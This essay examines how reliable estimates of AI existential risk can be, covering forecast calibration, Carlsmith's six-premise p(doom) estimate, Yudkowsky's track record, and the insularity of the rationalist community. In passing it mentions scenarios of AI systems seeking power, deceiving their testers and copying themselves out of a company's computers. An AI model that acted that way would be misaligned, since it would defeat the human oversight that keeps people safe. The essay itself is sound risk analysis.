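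A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has struck a human civilisation hard enough to destroy it, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains why the same approach fails for AI. There have been too few deaths from AI to form a trend, and any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

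Tetlock is now involved in a project that comes closer to the asteroid method. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI forecasters estimate the chances of losses of many sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford reports that they give the largest loss less than a 0.5% chance by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People will be able to score the forecasts of smaller losses. But while large and small asteroids obey the same physics, a software error that costs a bank a billion pounds may have little in common with a machine that escapes human control.

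Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record is almost no evidence of how well she estimates very small probabilities, so it gives little reason to trust such an estimate when she has no comparison class or theory to support it. They imagine two forecasters who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for there to be a 95% chance that the first outscores the second under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

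Those enormous figures apply only if the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only where their forecasts do, and most of the luck cancels out. The number of questions needed then falls to roughly 100,000 under either rule, of which only about 1,000 concern events with a chance below 1%. An organiser could realistically collect forecasts on that many questions, especially from AI forecasters. A general habit of exaggerating small risks is easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. They are still right about extinction, because nobody can write a thousand similar questions and wait to learn the answers.

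Even moderately small probabilities take a long time to check. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to each of many independent events, and a critic suspects that such events really happen 10% of the time. Statisticians usually accept a 5% chance of faulting a forecaster who is right, and want at least an 80% chance of catching one who is wrong. The number of resolved predictions they need is then

n = (1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.10 × 0.90))² / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 185

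Suppose a forecaster gives each of a set of events a 5% chance, and a critic says the chance is really 10%. It takes about 185 predictions to test who is right. About nine of the events should happen if the forecaster is right and about 18 if the critic is. This calculation uses multipliers of 1.96 and 0.84, which correspond to a 5% chance of rejecting the forecaster's figure when it is right and an 80% chance of rejecting it when the critic is right. By the same standards, telling a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 2 in 1,000 takes nearly 10,000 predictions, and more if the events tend to happen together, as AI milestones do.

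A single event can tell us little about whether the chance that AI destroys humanity this century is 5% or 10%. If AI doesn't destroy humanity, that outcome was 95% likely under the first estimate and 90% likely under the second, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Someone who began undecided between the two would end up 51% confident in the 5% estimate. Better evidence has to come from predictions about earlier steps, such as whether AI systems will deceive the people testing them.

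Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on these estimates, and should prefer policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. The essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't follow from anything about probability, and governments already reverse it for some products, such as new drugs, which companies have to show are safe before selling them.

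In 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan thought that if any group's estimates deserved credit, it was the superforecasters', but superforecasters have since done worse than the experts on AI. The two have also written more about how quickly AI is improving. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They take seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, and plan to test it regularly. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. They favour a broad set of defences, with more attention to society's ability to withstand harm, and this policy doesn't depend on estimating the probability of extinction.

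### Can anyone forecast a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper had a more general objection, which would apply even to a forecaster with an excellent record. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will discover later. Anyone who could would already have discovered it. The physicist David Deutsch developed the point in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), noting that people in 1900 had never conceived of the internet or nuclear power, so they did not give them even a low probability.

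Deutsch's example shows that the betting argument assumes the forecaster can list all the possibilities. She can include "something I haven't thought of", but she has little basis for assigning it a probability.

Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who present a podcast influenced by Popper and Deutsch, have applied this criticism to rationalists and effective altruists. They object to calculations that combine a measured quantity, such as the number of lives a charity saves, with a guess about the far future, as though the two deserved equal trust. Masrani accepts such calculations when people can define the options and consequences clearly and "repeat many trials". *Maximum Expected Utility as a Normative Ideal*, a reply published on Masrani's website, argues that maximising expected value is always the best standard. Both positions could be true, because an ideal reasoner might always maximise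 expected value, while a person who can't list the possibilities might come closer to that ideal by working to understand the problem before putting numbers on it.

Popper's argument rules out knowing what a discovery will be, but not estimating whether one will come. At the start of 2025 nobody knew how AI systems would solve the next set of FrontierMath problems, yet the median forecaster in the AI Digest survey predicted the year's final score almost exactly. Progress can be regular when thousands of people are working on many similar problems, even though each solution is a surprise. Extinction depends more on a few particular discoveries, such as a way to control machines more capable than their makers, and forecasters have no trend in such discoveries to extrapolate. Popper's argument is therefore weak against forecasts of test scores and much stronger against a p(doom) for 2100.

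Good predictions don't prove understanding, as Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, emphasises in *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers*. Mathematicians have shown that a program can become well calibrated without any knowledge of the subject, by correcting for its own past errors, provided it gets a steady supply of outcomes. A forecaster's calibration on last year's questions is therefore poor evidence that she understands what would make an AI system dangerous.

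### Risk, uncertainty and ranges

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight proposed using "risk" for chances that people can measure, as fire insurers do, and "uncertainty" for chances that they can't. John Maynard Keynes drew a similar line in 1937. He thought there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for a European war, the price of copper in twenty years or the obsolescence of a new invention.

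In the forecasting tournaments, Mellers and colleagues showed that volunteers could give useful probabilities for unique political events a few months away, including some that Keynes would probably have said had no calculable probability. But his example of the copper price was twenty years off, and there is little evidence of forecasting skill over such periods. The difference between risk and uncertainty looks more like a matter of degree than Knight's definitions suggest, and the fate of humanity under advanced AI is near the uncertain end.

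Some philosophers would keep probabilities but replace the single number with an imprecise credence, a range such as 1% to 20%, when the evidence is poor. Suppose a forecaster is evenly torn between a theory that puts the risk at 1% and another that puts it at one in a million. Under the usual rules, she should report the average, about 0.5%. Almost all of that figure comes from the more alarming theory, even though she thinks the two equally likely. Unlike the average, a range would show how far apart the theories are.

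Using a range instead of a single probability can lead someone to turn down a sure gain, as the philosopher Adam Elga showed in 2010 with a pair of bets. The first loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But a person whose credence runs from 10% to 80% can find reason to refuse each one. At 80%, the first bet loses her $5 on average, and at 10% the second loses her $7.50. If she refuses both, she gives up the certain $5. With any single credence, she would have accepted at least one.

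She can avoid this by judging the bets together when she knows that both are coming. Choosing where the range should begin and end is harder. Someone who can't defend an estimate of 5% may also be unable to defend a range of 1% to 20%, which requires her to justify two numbers instead of one.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University makes another proposal in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). He imagines a die with one starred side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen. One side in six is known to have a star, and Lohn calls this fraction the belief in a star. Up to four sides in six could have one, and he calls this fraction the plausibility. Someone who had to name a single probability might say one in three, the share of the seen sides that have a star. All three numbers are reasonable answers to different questions.

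The method shows that the same probability can reflect very different amounts of evidence. Lohn divides an expert's view into evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance, which add up to 1. He then calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the sum of the evidence for and against. An expert who says 25% could mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance. In principle, a sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could agree that the evidence for catastrophe is 0.0005 and differ only on the evidence against it.

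Lohn acknowledges that his arithmetic has problems of its own. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. Nobody can check these new quantities against outcomes either. His practical advice is easier to accept. He suggests that officials keep asking experts for a probability, and also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

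### Deciding without a trusted number

Karnofsky's traveller only needs to know whether her chance of using the insurance is above 2%, not the exact chance. At 2%, the expected refund equals the $10 price. Officials can treat estimates of AI risk in the same way. Suppose a safety measure would prevent one in ten AI disasters, and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The table shows what two people should conclude if one puts the risk at 0.4% and the other at 3%.

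| Cost of the measure | Worthwhile if the risk is above | At 0.4% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
| $10 billion | 1% | No | Yes |
| $100 billion | 10% | No | No |

Their estimates differ by a factor of more than seven, but they need to argue only about the $10 billion measure. For that measure, the government might start with a cheaper trial or pay for research that could narrow the gap. A range can be enough for a decision if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

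This stops working when people treat the loss as practically infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, the threshold falls almost to zero and nearly any probability justifies nearly any expense, so it no longer matters whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%.

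Officials also need to know how much a measure would reduce the risk, which they can't learn from p(doom). Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that asteroid risk has a clear baseline, which is what would happen if nobody tried to deflect the asteroid. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Two people who both say 10% may therefore be assuming quite different amounts of safety work. Alexander describes a possible remedy, in which AI forecasters give probabilities for every combination of the relevant background conditions and then compare cases that differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, more than a human team could work through. At least one company is trying something similar, though no study has tested how well it works.

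An accurate forecast can still leave people unprepared. Harford retells a story about a large mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their figures may have been right, but they had not seriously considered whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Harford thinks they would have done better to hire a science fiction writer.

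Recht (2026), in *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, argues that people mostly want to know what to do if the forecast is wrong, and that they can't learn this from error bars. In *Qualitative Forecasts*, he discusses an alternative recommended by the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, the "reference narrative", which is a story of what people realistically expect to happen. A government could write one about an AI system that copies itself out of a company's computers, and work out who would shut down what. The exercise would be useful whether the chance of an escape was 1% or 20%.

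Recht also thinks that numbers can do political harm. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) draws on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who calls quantified risk assessments "technologies of hubris". When experts turn a public choice into a technical calculation, people without the right training lose their say in it. This can happen, but published numbers also give outsiders something to challenge, as titotal's criticism of the AI 2027 model showed, while errors in a story are harder to find. Friedman and colleagues recommend using numerical estimates alongside verbal ones. Readers of a vivid scenario could then see how likely its author thinks it is.

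## Does explicit reasoning make people overconfident?

A forecaster who works out a probability step by step may trust the result more than she should. Her argument may contain a mistake she hasn't noticed, and multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make the answer far too low or too high. If skill in reasoning mostly helps people defend what they already believe, training could also make her more confident without making her more accurate. Critics who accuse rationalists of overconfidence usually point to Yudkowsky, who is almost certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

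### When the argument itself is wrong

A scientist who calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening has really calculated its chance if her argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for the other possibility. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

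where P(X | A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the scientist's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. A physicist discussing whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a black hole that destroyed the Earth spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that physicists have made a mistake somewhere is far greater than that.

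Errors are common even in careful work. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. They divide possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* had a calculation error, which its makers later fixed, and critics also disputed the model's growth curve.

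The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. A forecaster is 80% sure that the argument is sound, and would put the risk at 30% if it were not. Her overall estimate should be

0.99 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.852

or about 85%. A stronger conclusion would hardly change this. If the argument implied 99.99%, she would still only reach 86%. To be 99% sure overall, she would need at least 98.6% confidence in the argument, even if it made catastrophe certain.

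Sceptics have to make the correction too. A sceptic who has an argument that the risk is 0.1%, is also 80% confident in that argument, and would otherwise estimate 30% should say 6%. The formula moves everyone towards the estimate they would give without the argument, but it doesn't determine what that estimate should be. If the worried forecaster's estimate without her argument were 1% instead of 30%, her answer would be 79%.

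A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments that each have a 20% chance of being flawed have only a 4% chance of both being flawed, which would raise the worried forecaster's estimate from 85% to 96%. Arguments about AI are rarely independent. Several may assume, for example, that an advanced system will pursue goals consistently, and all of them would fail if it did not.

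### Multiplying the steps

A long argument can seem convincing because each of its steps seems convincing. If each of six steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Writing down these probabilities protects a reader from agreeing with each step in turn and ending up sure of the conclusion.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method for the best-known estimate of its kind while working at Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

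| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or hacking | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power harmfully are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
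| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever he had been thinking about. Because the premises' probabilities are multiplied together, small changes to each can change the result a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to under 2%. By May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, his estimate was above 10%.

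In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky says he thinks that multiplying the probabilities of the stages leading to an event usually gives an answer that is too low. His example is the 2016 American election. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

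Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People underestimate how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened. For example, a Trump who had won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. People also treat a stage as necessary when the event could happen without it. Finally, they prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

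Calibration training may strengthen the preference for moderate probabilities, which is awkward for rationalists. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that people who have read about overconfidence are reluctant to give any step 90%. Suppose that each of six steps really has a 95% chance. The conclusion then has a 74% chance, but a forecaster who is underconfident about each step and gives it 80% will calculate 26%.

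The choice of outcome to divide into steps matters just as much. This was the weakness in Muehlhauser's claim that a good outcome needs several things to go right. If catastrophe needs six things to happen, each with an 80% chance, the risk is 26%, but if survival needs six such things, the risk is 74%.

Carlsmith knew of these objections and agreed that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. He suggested adding a percentage point or two for that. He also tried a version with three premises, which again gave about 5%. This is a weak check because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent, but he fairly pointed out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to happen.

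There is little evidence about whether the method helps. Yudkowsky's main example is a single election, and he writes that he has "never used this style of reasoning". In the discussion of his post, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project recalled that its top forecasters had used the method "all the time". Both could be right, because a forecaster who often sees her questions resolve can learn whether multiplying probabilities makes her estimates too low.

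### Does skill help people defend their own side?

Myside bias is the tendency to look for and judge evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinions. In a well-known experiment, Dan Kahan and colleagues found signs that skill with numbers could make it worse. They gave people invented data about gun control and crime. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* uses a version of the problem with these figures:

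| Cities | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| With gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without it, so in this data the cities with gun control did better. Someone who compared only the number of cities where crime rose, 223 with gun control and 107 without, could wrongly conclude that gun control increases crime.

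Kahan and colleagues varied which answer was correct. People who were good with numbers were more likely than others to find the correct answer only when it suited their politics, so the most numerate people were also the most divided. If this result were sound, it would be bad news for a movement that tries to improve thinking by teaching probability.

The finding that numerate people are more prone to politically motivated reasoning has mostly failed to replicate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) list one successful independent replication, six failures and three mixed results in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They then repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics, using a type of sample that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly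 when the correct answer suited their side. More numerate people did better, by the same amount whether or not the correct answer suited their side.

Skill therefore doesn't seem to increase the bias, but it doesn't remove it either. In three studies with 2,799 participants, McKenna and Dunning (2024) also found a bias unrelated to numeracy (*Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*). People reached correct conclusions more often when they liked those conclusions, but often for the wrong reasons, and statistical training did not reduce this. An earlier review, *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, had found that the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

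None of these researchers studied rationalists or opinions about AI. Still, Yudkowsky feared early on that knowledge of biases would mainly give people more ways to dismiss arguments they disliked, and these results make that fear look somewhat exaggerated. They also give a clever person who knows statistics no reason to think she is less partisan than other people, whether she is a safety researcher whose career depends on AI being dangerous or an engineer whose career depends on it being safe.

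### Yudkowsky's record

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay suggesting that humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI and should try to "die with dignity". The researcher Ben Garfinkel thought that many readers were giving this too much weight because of who had written it. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, replied with six examples of what he considered overconfidence:

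- In 1999 Yudkowsky expected molecular nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and thought it would probably wipe out humanity unless superhuman AI came first.
- In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to have some crucial insight and build an AI that improved itself with extraordinary speed.
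- By the early 2010s he put the risk of doom at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps.
- He relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave.
- He never publicly took account of these mistakes when making later forecasts.

Garfinkel called the list "cherry-picked" and said a full survey would look better. He still took the danger seriously, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent.

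Yudkowsky's defenders objected most to the two oldest examples. He was about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology, and his website tells readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The forecast for his own team also came with the warning that it was "only a guess". Garfinkel answered that the nanotechnology forecast closely resembles his present one, because both predict that a new technology will soon kill everyone.

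The later examples are harder to judge. Leading AI systems have needed enormous amounts of computing power, which counts heavily against the idea that a small team in a basement could build one. Nobody knows yet whether progress will become explosive once AI can do all the research. Some AI safety researchers still accept the coherence arguments, and Garfinkel later had doubts about including them.

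A list of mistakes also can't show how often Yudkowsky was right. He expected advanced AI sooner than Cotra did, and opinion has since moved towards his view. In late 2021 he gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave it 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky, but it only doubles the odds of his view relative to Christiano's.

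The safety researcher Richard Ngo made the strongest reply to Garfinkel. He argued that people who make no bold claims have no bad predictions to find, so for an original thinker "a mixed track record is the price of entry". But Ngo also considered Yudkowsky systematically overconfident. Yudkowsky's record is much better evidence that he can notice a danger before others do than that he can judge its size correctly.

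Eliezer Yudkowsky has not become more cautious since. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is their conclusion about any superhuman AI built with methods like today's. They are nearly certain that building one would cause human extinction, though they think governments could still prevent it from being built.

Yudkowsky reaches this conclusion by arguing that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it, not by multiplying premises. An amateur, for example, can't guess a chess champion's moves but knows who will win. This argument could justify great confidence only for someone who was almost sure that the comparison was sound. Chess predictions can draw on records of millions of games between strong and weak players, but there are no records of conflicts between humans and superhuman machines.

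Some figures attributed to Yudkowsky may also leave out the chance that his argument is wrong. Commenters on Garfinkel's post had heard that Yudkowsky put the risk at 99.99%, and one suspected that this figure assumed none of his claims was too pessimistic. If so, the figure was P(X | A), the risk if his argument is sound, and his overall estimate would be lower.

He is an odd example of the dangers of explicit probabilities. In 2021 he wrote that he avoided turning his intuitions about when advanced AI would arrive into probabilities, because he feared the numbers would be "stupider" than the intuitions. His near-certainty comes more from a theory he finds compelling than from arithmetic.

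### Is this a rationalist failing?

Other people who reason in much the same way reach very different estimates of the risk of doom. Garfinkel's is a few per cent, Carlsmith's was above 10%, and Alexander's has been between 20% and 33%. In the AI Digest survey of people who mostly expected human-level machines soon, a quarter put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or less. This spread is evidence that rationalist methods do not push everyone towards certainty of doom.

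Such a wide range is also a sign of overconfidence, because people at opposite ends of it can't all be close to the truth. Disagreement alone can reveal overconfidence, as a survey of another group shows. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, had noticed that many people were very confident about where AI was going. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), he asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, requesting ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer.

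For one question in Carlini (2025), people predicted what share of human contestants the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. They could give a range as wide as 0% to 100%, but their ranges were so narrow and varied that at least half were bound to miss, whatever the result. If people were well calibrated, only about a tenth should miss. Carlini found the same overconfidence across all the questions, which matters because a single surprise can make many well-calibrated people miss at once.

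Overconfidence affected believers and sceptics alike. Some respondents were sure that in 2027 AI would still lose to most of the human contestants, although Carlini thought that an existing model could probably already beat half of them. Many thought it likely that AI would not be the first to prove any theorem, and anyone whose range included only zero is now wrong. At the other extreme, a few gave nearly a 100% chance to events that most respondents thought would not happen by 2030. People who thought the cost of training a model could reach tens of billions of dollars gave wider ranges than those who were sure it would stay below a billion.

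Carlini had not yet scored the answers, and his readers are not a random sample. But one would expect overconfidence from almost any group. Alpert and Raiffa's subjects were far too sure of their general knowledge, whereas in LessWrong's own survey, its members were only mildly overconfident.

The Good Judgment Project provides better evidence about cause because it assigned training to volunteers at random, and the training improved their calibration. Explicit reasoning therefore seems to reduce overconfidence on questions that resolve within a year. The charge of overconfidence applies more to some leading rationalists than to ordinary members, and it applies most where no feedback can correct them. Even the AI Futures Project, which publishes its ranges and revises them often, considered a speed-up in AI research very unlikely and soon afterwards concluded that it had happened.

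### The community's own remedies

Rationalists have long worried about clever arguments for strange conclusions. In a 2013 essay, Alexander described reading a series of books that proposed incompatible versions of ancient history. Each persuaded him until he read the next. He concluded that people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones in an unfamiliar subject should mostly ignore arguments and keep the beliefs they had. He called this attitude "epistemic learned helplessness".

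Bayes' rule explains why this can be sensible. If a skilled writer could make a false theory sound as convincing as a true one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and how convincing a theory sounds should not change anyone's odds. Alexander's evidence was his own experience, and no trial has tested the advice. It can also lead people to dismiss sound warnings. Someone who had followed it strictly in February 2020 would have ignored the early warnings about Covid-19 until the authorities repeated them. Alexander puts the risk from AI as high as one in three, so he evidently doesn't follow the advice strictly on that subject.

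Averaging has more support, and part of the case for it is a mathematical certainty. For any group of forecasters,

average Brier score = Brier score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

where the variance is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Suppose half of a group gives an event 95% and the other half gives it 5%. Whatever happens, one half scores 0.0025 and the other 0.9025, for an average of 0.4525. The average forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A person who can't tell which forecasters to trust will therefore do at least as well with their average as with one chosen at random, though she may do much worse than the best of them. The same is true of several models of one event.

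Taking the median also improved accuracy in the 2022 existential risk tournament. But averaging can't correct an error that everybody shares, such as the forecasters' underestimate of AI's progress in mathematics in that tournament.

The third remedy is to give some weight to the outside view. Carlsmith had two outside-view doubts about his own report. He thought his account of the danger was "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also knew that most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts when choosing his probabilities, but admitted that he could do so only "hazily".

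Forecasters who reported using comparison classes did better in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments, but superforecasters' habit of expecting slow change made their AI forecasts worse. The most obvious comparison class for predictions of extinction is earlier predictions of the end of the world, all of which failed. But nobody would be here to count one that had come true, so that record is less reassuring than it looks. Predictions that people could have lived to see come true, such as Yudkowsky's forecast of advanced nanotechnology by 2010, are a fairer test.

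## Is the rationalist community too closed to correct its mistakes?

When Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from AI, he tried to allow for the influence of his friends and colleagues, most of whom already worried about it. Critics think the whole community has this problem. Many of its members read the same essays, take money from the same donors, and work and live with one another, so they could easily share a mistake without noticing.

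Critics argue that this closeness makes the group's judgements less accurate and that it has harmed people. These two claims need separate evidence. Crimes by people on the fringe of the community don't show that its forecasts of AI progress are wrong. Even if those forecasts are accurate, it can still be unsafe for someone to depend on a single organisation for her job, home and friends.

### How much agreement is worth

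Averaging forecasts works because people's errors partly cancel out, but the errors they share do not. When the organisers of the AI Digest survey gave participants an out-of-date revenue figure, for example, averaging could not correct it. Suppose each of n forecasters makes errors with variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r. At r = 0, one person's error tells us nothing about another's, and at r = 1, everybody makes the same error. The error of their average forecast then has a variance of

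s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent forecasters has an error variance of s²/m. If we set the two equal and solve for m, the n forecasters are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If the errors of 100 people correlate at 0.5, those people are worth 100/50.5, or about two. Suppose each of them is typically ten years out when dating some AI milestone. The average of 100 independent forecasters would typically be one year out, but the average of these 100 would be about seven years out.

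The table shows how many independent forecasters a group is worth.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A group of any size is never worth more than 1/r independent forecasters. At a correlation of 0.5, the hundred people would gain almost nothing by recruiting 900 more like themselves. One equally skilled outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add as much as one more independent forecaster, as long as her forecast got about a third of the weight. An outsider whose typical error was twice as large would still add a quarter as much. A group that is hard to join or argue with therefore loses the people who could improve its forecasts most.

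The formula depends on the correlation between people's errors, not between their opinions. People who have all found the right answer agree completely but share no error. Nobody has measured this correlation, r, for rationalists' beliefs about AI, and nobody can measure it for their beliefs about extinction, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Outsiders share errors too, as when most superforecasters and most researchers who publish at AI conferences underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Correlated errors are a reason to count a consensus as fewer independent opinions than the number of people who share it, but not a reason to believe the opposite.

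### Shared reading, money and homes

The main study of how the community produces its beliefs is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They studied the wider network of people worried about AI, in which rationalists overlap with effective altruists, and called it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

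One argument begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the community's forums, and chooses a career in reducing the risks from AI. She takes a job at an AI company and reads research papers from the forums in her spare time. Colleagues who took the same route will have met much the same arguments. This could give them the same blind spots, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Medical students also finish their training with many shared beliefs, most of them true.

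Recruitment also affects surveys of expert opinion. Many of the experts in the 2022 existential risk tournament had ties to this network, so their median estimate of the risk from AI partly reflected opinion within that network.

The network depends on a few donors. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, an online publication about AI. Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith all worked at Open Philanthropy when they produced their estimates. They used different methods, but their reports probably amount to fewer than three independent opinions.

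The philosopher David Thorstad has written a series of essays on how effective altruists form their beliefs. *Epistemics (Part 1)* (Thorstad, 2023) describes three ways money can distort research. It buys prestige, for example through institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. It draws scholars to topics they would not otherwise have chosen. It also shifts published opinion towards what donors believe, which can happen even without dishonesty if donors reward work that seems right to them. His examples include $1.5 million in prizes for short arguments about the risks of AI. He presented this as a sketch and did not try to measure how far opinion had moved.

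Personal ties are close as well. METR, whose measurements many AI forecasts depend on, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. Paul Christiano, who founded that centre after working at OpenAI, later became head of safety at the American government's AI standards centre. He is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources said people generally handle such conflicts of interest in good faith. Academics often marry each other too, but they are spread over many more cities and employers. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than a stranger he would have to check. Each such choice is reasonable, but together these choices keep out people with different ideas.

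### Whom members trust

If fifty people defer to the same respected writer's estimate, averaging their answers only recovers that estimate. Thorstad observes that although anyone can post on the effective altruists' forum, readers are much more likely to believe its celebrities. He questions whether Yudkowsky deserves the respect he gets, given his record of failed predictions.

*Ingroup deference*, an essay about when a member should trust her own group more than other people, proposes that she look at how the group came to its belief. If its members began with ordinary views and changed them after doing research, they probably learned something that others haven't, and she should move towards their view. If their view was unusual from the start, it mostly reflects who joined, and she should move back towards what outsiders think.

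By this standard, the community's fear of AI gets a mixed result. Yudkowsky came to it by working through the details, which counts in its favour, but many of his followers joined a movement already built around it. One reader objected that people who are open to science-fiction possibilities deserve extra trust if such possibilities keep coming true. The essay's author replied that outsiders can see the same record, so a member needs some reason to think she interprets it better than they do.

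### Forum posts in place of journals

In most academic fields, anonymous experts review a paper before publication and can reject it or demand changes. Thorstad points out that effective altruists often publish blog posts, podcasts and foundation reports instead. When a foundation commissions reviews, the reviewers often share the movement's outlook and have no power to stop publication. These writers also tend to cite one another, so a claim with one original source can appear to have many.

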